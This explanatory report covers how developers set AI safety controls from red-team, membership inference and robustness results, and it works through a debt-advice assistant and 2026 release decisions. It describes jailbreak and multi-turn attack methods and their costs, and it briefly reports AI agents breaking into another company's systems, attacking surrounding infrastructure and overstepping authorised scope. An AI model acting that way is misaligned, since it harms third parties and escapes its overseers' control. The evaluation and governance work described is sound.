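# Calibrating AI safety controls with red-team results, privacy leakage tests and robustness assessments

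## What the controls are and what the three kinds of test measure

Calibrating safety controls means using test results to decide how strict they should be. A control is any adjustable measure that limits harm from a deployed AI model, such as a filter on requests or a rule about who may use the model. Developers get much of their evidence for these settings from three kinds of test. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. In membership inference, a tester tries to determine whether a given record was in the model's training data. Robustness tests measure how well the system's behaviour holds up when someone alters its inputs.

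Suppose that a debt-advice company fine-tunes a general-purpose language model (trains it further) on the records of 10,000 customers and puts the resulting assistant on its public website. A visitor might get the assistant to help with something harmful and unrelated to debt, such as writing a phishing email, which the underlying model can still do. Someone who can guess what a neighbour would have put on the company's intake form (name, address, employer) might work out that the form was in the training data, and therefore that the neighbour had sought debt advice. The assistant might also behave well on clean questions but badly on ones that are garbled or that an attacker has reworded. The company has several controls against these risks, and each has a downside.

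### The controls and what tightening them costs

The most familiar control is a detector, a separate program that scores every request or answer for how harmful it looks. The detector blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The company can change the threshold without retraining anything, as *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a detector for models that handle both images and text, points out. The harmless requests that get stopped are often ones that only sound harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a pupil who asks how not to "bomb" a test at school.

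The side effects of these controls vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on detectors for Anthropic's Claude models, reports that they added 0.38% to the refusal rate on a sample of real conversations and 23.7% to the computing bill. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial. Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were much broader. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model, because the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in those diversions. Anthropic had improved the detector by rewriting the rules it learns from and retraining it. Loosening the old detector's threshold would also have reduced diversions, but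 it would have let more dangerous questions through.

To protect the people in its records, the company can add random noise to what the model learns at each step of fine-tuning, so that no single customer has much influence on the model. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on that influence, set by the parameters ε and δ. But the noise also interferes with what the model learns from everybody else, which makes its answers worse. One measure of this decline is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss (lower is better). *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to check how much quality a model keeps under a privacy defence. The company can change a threshold in an afternoon, but changing the noise setting requires a new training run.

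A limit on attempts restricts how many requests one account may send, or how many of its requests may be blocked before the company suspends it. The limit slows attackers down, which gives the company time to notice them, but it doesn't make any single attack less likely to work. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable method that defeats safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. It aimed instead to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Such limits can also restrict legitimate heavy users. If the company wants to connect attempts with one another, it must keep logs, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models, including traffic from business customers.

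Access tiers apply stricter safeguards to some users than to others. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets it with its safeguards on, and a small group of vetted organisations gets it with some of them lifted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for security professionals, while the generally available models block most cyber work. OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to vetted customers, whose requests must by default come from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Vetting requires staff and shuts out honest people who cannot prove who they are. Someone who steals an upper-tier account also faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user does. The debt-advice company might need only two tiers, one for anonymous visitors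 and one for signed-in customers.

Finally, the company can withhold release. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online-safety regulator, counts it as good practice to keep the option of stopping a roll-out if testers find too many weaknesses. OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Withholding a model loses the developer revenue and also keeps the model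 from every harmless user.

### Counting a detector's errors

To set its threshold, the debt-advice company needs to know how often the detector misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose its staff label 200 requests as harmful and 2,000 as harmless, and the company runs the detector on all of them with the threshold at 0.8.

| Detector's decision at threshold 0.8 | 200 harmful requests | 2,000 harmless requests |
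|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 20 |
| Passed | 50 | 1,980 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 20 of 2,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 might lead the detector to flag 180 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones, for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Each threshold has its own pair of rates, and engineers call the pair for the threshold in use the operating point.

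AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The company's requests make 200 × 2,000 = 400,000 such pairs, and if the harmful request has the higher score in 388,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so AUROC can help the company choose between detectors but not set a detector's threshold.

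Monitoring only the AUROC can miss a serious rise in the FPR, because raising every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push more harmless requests over the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They took detectors that read a language model's internal activations, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze both, and then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released update. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. A similar rise on the company's test set would increase the number of wrongly flagged requests from 20 to about 300.

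"Calibration" has two senses in this work. Calibrating a control means tuning its setting to meet a target. For an FPR of 1%, the company scores its 2,000 harmless requests, sorts the scores and puts the threshold where it flags 20 of them. Those requests are its calibration set. The company has to check the threshold on other requests, because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to set it. Statisticians also call a detector calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the requests it rates 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. A detector can have either property without the other. Scores that run from −40 to 12 can't be read as probabilities, but the company can still find the threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests. A detector with accurate probabilities can have a threshold that turns away half the customers.

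### What each kind of test takes in and gives out

In red teaming, testers with a time budget and a rule for judging success attack a system, normally with its safeguards on. Ofcom describes four steps: set up the team and its objectives, devise attacks and enter them, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings. The results are a set of successful attacks, a record of the effort they took, and an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtained the harmful result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cautions that this rate varies between sessions and is misleading as a way to compare different applications. Effort may be more informative. Anthropic's external bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made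 progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Such findings can inform decisions about the detector, attempt limits, access tiers and release. They don't help decide how much noise to add in training unless the red team also tried to obtain customer data.

A membership inference test uses the trained model and two sets of records: members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not. The attack scores each record and flags it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The tester sets the threshold to give a chosen FPR, the share of non-members wrongly flagged. The TPR is the share of members correctly flagged. Random guessing at an FPR of 1% gives a TPR of 1%, which serves as the baseline. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack on GPT-2, a small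 and old language model, after fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. The attack had an AUROC of 0.98 and found 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, but only 14.0% at 0.1%. The low-FPR figures matter most because an attacker who is almost always right about a few people can harm them. On news articles, the same attack found 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning but only 1.5%, barely above guessing, after LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Such results help developers decide how much noise to add in training and which training method to use. They also help set access rules, since this attack works only if outsiders can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text.

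To measure robustness, a tester takes a fixed set of inputs for which the right behaviour is known and adds altered versions of them. The tester also has to specify which alterations count, such as spelling mistakes, paraphrases, or changes that an adversary picks. The results are the rate of correct behaviour on the originals, the rate on the altered versions, and the drop between them. For some systems and some alterations, a mathematical proof can give a stronger result than sampling, which is called certified robustness. Because the inputs stay the same, the company can compare last month's assistant with this month's, which is hard to do with red-team results. One of Anthropic's partners gave Fable 5 harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, both plain and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. That is a good result against known techniques,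 but a developer can prepare for techniques that are already public, so an adaptive attack designed against the particular defence is a harder test. The company can use the size of the drop to set its threshold, and also its attempt limit if success rises as an attacker tries more variations.

### Why a score sets no control by itself

Suppose a company's red team reports an attack success rate of 2%. Whether the threshold should move depends on several things the red team did not measure, starting with how much harm the company will allow. The company needs to state that limit as a requirement that a result can clearly meet or miss. Some developers set out the requirement and the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. Without a requirement, developers may optimise whatever metric is available. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*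 (2026) reports that the Jev filter achieved its best F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, at a threshold of 0.60. It also notes that a threshold chosen this way does not necessarily give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

The company may even adjust the wrong control. A refusal can come from the filter or from the model behind it, and the usual total counts both. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. In one comparison, a system with one filter refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. A system with another filter refused 91, but all of those refusals came from the model. Adjusting the second filter's threshold because of that total would have been a waste of time, at least against the attack tested.

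A score also depends on who is attacking and with what, so the company needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what resources, and what harm would follow. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used safety filter from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. Against instructions that attackers plant in material for AI agents to read, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. The debt-advice company could probably accept the lower detection rate while its assistant only answers typed questions, but not once the assistant starts opening customers' documents and acting on them. The choice of test prompts also affects the results. In the Jev study, harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection got almost no answers over a wide range of thresholds, while the threshold made much more difference for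 harmful prompts from another collection, XSTest. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the assistant receives 20,000 harmless requests a day, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the number wrongly flagged from 200 to 1,000, but catches 15 more of every 100 harmful requests. That is worthwhile if the model is dangerous enough. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it chose a wider safety margin because the model's cyber capabilities had grown, and accepted that this would block some benign uses. But if the worst thing a visitor can plausibly get from the debt-advice assistant is a phishing email that other free tools would also write, then turning away another 800 harmless requests a day from people in money trouble is probably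 the worse mistake.

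## Stating the requirement and the decision rule before testing

Suppose the debt-advice company requires that fewer than 5% of attempts to get its assistant to help with fraud succeed. Its red team will make 200 attempts, and the company will launch if four or fewer succeed. If the true success rate were 5%, this would happen only about 2.6% of the time, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Now suppose six attempts succeed and somebody asks for another round. If the true rate is 5% and the company keeps running rounds of 200 on the unchanged assistant, it has nearly a one-in-four chance of a lucky pass within ten rounds. It could pass sooner by raising the limit to 8%, or by deciding that two of the six emails weren't really usable.

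This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because each change can seem reasonable to people who have seen the result and have a launch date to meet. The company should therefore write down the limit, the number of attempts, the definition of a success and the response to each outcome before the testers start.

Publishing a limit also lets outsiders notice if it changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the example of xAI, whose draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. The company's Grok 4 model exceeded them on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, released in August 2025, no longer included them. This sequence doesn't establish why xAI removed the thresholds.

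### From a usage policy to a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. The process covers only safeguards against misuse, so the debt-advice company would have to extend it to cover data leakage and everyday robustness.

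The developer first states the requirement, which AISI suggests doing by rewording existing policies. For example, the rule "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. AISI also recommends naming the attackers and the assumptions. The debt-advice company might write that an anonymous visitor with a day to try and no special expertise must not be able to get the assistant to produce a usable phishing email.

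The second step is a plan that lists the safeguards. System safeguards, such as the company's detector, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as a sign-in page, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. For the company, that would include rechecking the detector's threshold whenever its supplier updates the underlying model, since Shire and Kim found that an update can multiply false alarms. AISI leaves protection against model theft out of the plan and accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

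The third step is to gather evidence, which can include red teaming of the whole system or single components, tests on existing sets of harmful prompts, and automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. The fourth step is to set a schedule for repeating the assessment, because new jailbreaks appear after launch. In the fifth, the developer uses the evidence and the schedule to justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI would like outside reviewers to criticise that justification, and the public to see at least a redacted version.

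The justification can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument about risk in a stated setting. A safety case makes one main claim, for example that fewer than 5% of fraud attempts by anonymous visitors will succeed on the company's website before the next review. This depends on narrower claims that the detector and the model together stopped enough of the red team's attempts, that the red team was at least as capable as the likely attackers, and that staff who read the logs would spot a new technique within a week. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence. A critic who doubts the red team's skill can then say which claim fails and what follows from that. If the company lets the assistant open customers' documents, the setting has changed and the company needs a new argument.

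Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls prevent harm even though the model has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The debt-advice company cannot make the first argument, because its underlying model can write phishing emails.

In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* said that a complete safety case, covering every risk over a system's lifetime, did not seem feasible for a frontier model, and offered partial templates as building blocks. AISI and its collaborators later worked through a narrower example about misuse, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises. In the example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort attackers need to evade its safeguards and uses this estimate in a model of real-world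 risk (a later section explains the calculation). After launch, the developer keeps collecting evidence, for instance by paying outsiders for new jailbreaks. The safety case specifies in advance that if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must improve the safeguards or change the deployment.

### Three rules for the debt-advice assistant

The company could write one rule for each kind of test.

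| Test | Metric | Limit | Pass at 95% confidence | Action after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Share of 200 attempts that obtain usable help with fraud | Below 5% | 4 or fewer succeed | Keep the assistant off the public website, lower the detector's threshold, and test again with 200 new attempts |
| Membership inference | Share of 1,000 customers' training records that the attack flags, at an FPR of 1% | Below 3% | 20 or fewer flagged | Discard the model and retrain with more noise |
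| Robustness | Share of 500 questions, all answered correctly when clean, that the assistant gets wrong after alteration | Below 10% | 38 or fewer wrong | Have a human adviser check every answer until a new version passes |

Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant whose true attack success rate was exactly at the 5% limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. To pass, the assistant therefore has to do much better in the test than the limit, with at most four successful attacks in 200 attempts, or 2%. This protects customers, but an assistant with a true rate of 2% would still fail the first test more than a third of the time. If the company finds that too strict, it can plan a larger test, but it can't add attempts after a narrow failure without losing the protection. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent samples of what real attackers will do, which is optimistic.

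The company has to choose the limits itself, because statistics can't supply them. It chose 3% for the leakage test because guessing alone would flag 1% of members, and it decided it could tolerate a little more than that. A company with more sensitive records might not tolerate that much. The company also has to cap wrongly blocked requests, because a detector that blocked every visitor would easily pass the red-team rule.

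### What developers have committed to

Large AI developers publish their own rules in safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The low totals are unsurprising because the criteria are deliberately ambitious and the field is young. The scores on individual criteria are more useful here.

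The study looks for paired thresholds: if a model's capability reaches one level, its safeguards must reach another. The better frameworks set out capability tiers with descriptions. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what safeguards against misuse should achieve, but no company scored above 10% for giving those safeguards a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

Another criterion is proof that the deployment measures are sufficient to meet their thresholds. The top score was 25%, which on the study's scale means limited information and sparse detail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all received it. Anthropic, for example, had committed to stress-testing its measures, and Amazon and Microsoft had committed to re-evaluating models with the measures in place, but these commitments leave undefined what result would be good enough.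 Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, described any outside check on whether the measures suffice, and both kept it optional.

The same companies did far better on procedure, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with development or deployment. An outsider can often learn from these documents who will make the decision, but seldom which test result would change it.

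These scores measure what companies wrote down. A developer with strict internal limits would score badly if its public document were vague, while one with detailed promises would score well even if it ignored them. Anthropic has also released a new version of its framework since the scoring, in February 2026.

Regulators have started to rely on these documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and vague promises would make that harder to settle. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria, some of them similar to the study's own. METR (2025),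 a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework with links to the Code's safety and security chapter. The sample has sections on model reports and their updates, responsibility for risk, readiness for serious incidents, and the events that should trigger a reassessment of the framework.

Even a developer that wanted to publish a numerical limit would have trouble choosing one that meant the same thing at another company. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, addresses this problem for biology. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily testers bypassed the safeguards and how capable the model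 was after a bypass. Because a company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers, the report recommends judging each major deployment separately. Developers would specify how requirements will tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier. Vetted researchers would get fuller access, with extra oversight to compensate. The report also makes a preliminary proposal for combining these elements into "safeguard levels" that indicate which attackers a deployment can withstand.

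### Two release decisions in September 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites as evidence Astra's score of 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development and expert-led tests in which it broke out of a hardened browser.

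OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says OpenAI's safety work targeted both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

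Part of the rule behind this decision had been public for more than 16 months. The April 2025 framework defined Critical and stated the principle that OpenAI wouldn't deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it didn't set the standard those safeguards had to meet. OpenAI had written that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified one, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. By 18 August, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had by then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale work continued.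 In its 1 September post, OpenAI both set out what the safeguards must prevent and concluded that Astra's were sufficient. The restriction to selected testers was also new, as the framework had mentioned limiting access to trusted users merely as one possible way to argue that a release is safe.

In the other decision, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The general principle was again public, since the framework also covers harm that a model causes on its own initiative, but the framework sets no maximum rate at which a model may overstep its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, mentions an alignment evaluation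 that can block a model from internal use, but does not give the score that blocks it. Outsiders can see that OpenAI acted on a bad result, which counts in its favour, but they cannot work out how close GPT-6.1 came to passing.

### Fixed limits or expert judgement

The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework had a firmer rule, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below. The 2025 revision replaced that ceiling with the "sufficiently minimize" wording, and Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts. The old rule still required someone to judge the remaining risk, but if they judged it to be above medium, OpenAI could not deploy the model.

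The main argument for fixed numerical limits is that other people can check them. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's new model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and refusals are only one layer of protection. But OpenAI published no minimum, so a reader can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the launch. A company under commercial pressure can nearly always find some way in which its new model is better than the old one, but meeting a limit set in advance is harder.

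The case for expert judgement is that tests can quickly become unreliable. Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark was hard to interpret because OpenAI suspected that material from the test had contaminated the result. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities and brought in experts. A rule tied to the original score would have depended on a number that OpenAI no longer trusted. Some useful tests also don't exist yet when the rule is written. After its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The tests used for a release can also change soon afterwards. In a 22 September note to the Astra system card,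 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

These are good reasons to let experts throw out a broken test or add a new one. They are much weaker reasons for leaving the pass mark unstated, since experts can still commit to a number for the tests they currently trust. Expert judgement is also safer when it makes the rule stricter than when it loosens it. Delaying a release over a weakness that the planned tests missed costs money and keeps a useful product from people for a while, but the public bears the risk when an expert decides that a failed test didn't matter. OpenAI's framework already restricts one kind of loosening. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise,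 and stays more protective than the competitor.

The debt-advice company can be stricter than that because its tests are cheap to repeat and its harms are easier to describe. It could let its security lead stop a launch even when all three tests pass. To launch after a failure, the company would have to change the assistant and test it again, or show in writing that the test was faulty and run a corrected one under the same limit.

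## Measuring a safeguard by red teaming

The debt-advice company will launch its assistant only if no more than four of 200 attempts to get help with fraud succeed. It still has to decide what counts as an attempt. A tester could send a harmful request once, send it 50 times and record a success if any of them works, or spend an hour trying to persuade the assistant to help. An assistant that passes under the first definition could easily fail under the other two.

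### Choosing the unit

Attack success rates are hard to compare when they are based on different definitions of an attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published test in which a new attack method scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and an older one scored 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, and the testers judged only the most promising answer. The older method had one try. Even if each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

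The company can't work out the success rate over many tries from the success rate on one try either. Suppose 20% of single tries succeed. If one request in five always works and the rest never do, 49 tries at each request will still succeed on only 20% of requests. But if every request has a 20% chance of working on each try, 49 tries will succeed on nearly all of them.

A one-try success rate is suitable for setting the detector's threshold, because the detector scores each request separately. Staff can keep the red team's requests, rescore them at several thresholds and count how many more each setting would block. To choose an attempt limit, the company needs to know the share of attacks that succeed within a given number of tries. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, reports this share in a tracker of attacks hidden in material an AI agent reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker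 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open Nvidia model 94.3%.

Results also depend on the length of the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with single requests and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives some of the figures. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% when attackers could continue the conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single requests but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its rate in conversations from 88% to roughly half that. Single requests would be a poor test of the debt-advice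 assistant, which talks to visitors at length.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, defines a "Resilience Gap" as the share of safe answers to ordinary harmful prompts minus the share once testers add known jailbreaks. It suggests that developers set a maximum gap for each type of harm before release. The gap can also be used to trigger retesting or the rollback of an update. But a less safe model can have a smaller gap. A model whose safe answers fall from 60% to 58% has a gap of two points, while one that falls from 99% to 90% has a gap of nine but is still much safer. A release rule therefore also needs to set a minimum share of safe answers under attack.

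Another option is to count the hours experts need to break a safeguard. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares two models released six months apart. His team at AISI broke the first in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for the second. The time can also vary by type of harm within a single model. One took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies calls this a rough metric. It depends on the team's skill, and attackers keep improving, so the same safeguard may take fewer hours to break next year. Still, hours are a natural guide for time-based controls, such as how often staff read the logs or how soon the company retests. If the red team needs two hours to find a working attack, a weekly log review could leave such an attack in use for days.

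Measuring attack effort in money helps to compare models and to decide which kinds of misuse need stronger safeguards before release, provided that testers spend the money in the same way each time. In a month-long challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, for $171,800 in prizes. That is one success per 29 attempts (3.4%) and $2.77 in prize money per success. None of these figures measures how hard it is to find one attack that works repeatedly, which someone planning serious misuse would want.

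### FAR.AI's comparison of four flagship models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tried to estimate the cost of such an attack in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the latest flagship models of four developers: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined the blocks at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

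The testers tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Test sets often include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one test set in which models answered 31% to 52% of the prompts without any attack. In its political category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt in ten. FAR.AI's requests seem to have less of this problem. When the testers sent each one ten times without an attack, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

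Running every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. FAR.AI ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%).

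| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. The expert made half as many attacks as the program, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. An expert attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and about 26 times on Gemini. But both searches found much the same weak spots. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to decide which domain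 to fix first, and hire an expert to find out how bad the problem is.

FAR.AI had also tested Grok 4.5's predecessor, Grok 4.3, two weeks earlier. Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. Testing only biology would have made the update look like a clear improvement.

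The results for requests sent without an attack suggest a reason. Filters in front of Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model produced anything, against 39% in chemistry and under 10% in the other domains. Gemini's filters blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Gemini either. Both developers seem to have built a biology filter that worked, and extending it to other domains would be an obvious thing to try. Other defences can work too, as GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted attacks in chemistry although its filters blocked under 3% of the requests in that domain. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing each safeguard alone as well as the whole system, because two safeguards that catch the same requests may be no better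 than one.

Timm and colleagues propose the same test as a "Minimal Standard", under which safeguards should ensure that nobody can readily find an attack of these kinds that reliably gets dangerous help from the model. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers' safeguards already stop. Passing is much less informative, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which a later section covers. Developers can therefore sensibly hold back a model that fails, but a pass is weak grounds for approving a release.

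### Where the $14,200 comes from

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it had spent on the random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That calculation fails when the number is zero, so for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the testers used a more elaborate formula. It estimates the average cost to an attacker who tries attacks one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about 100 more to be sure they are reliable:

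cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works × a correction for near-duplicates

When no attack in a test succeeds, the number of attempts an attacker needs could be infinite. To get a finite figure, FAR.AI assumed that a test of that size would find three working attacks on average, because the chance of finding none would then be e⁻³, or about 5%. For a test of 1,000 attacks, this means that about one attack in 333 works, so an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to find one. The rest of the formula converts this number into dollars.

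The formula gives 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200 on average. FAR.AI describes this as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong because some attackers will be lucky and spend less. If one attack in 333 worked, about 63% of attackers who searched at random would find one for less than the average cost.

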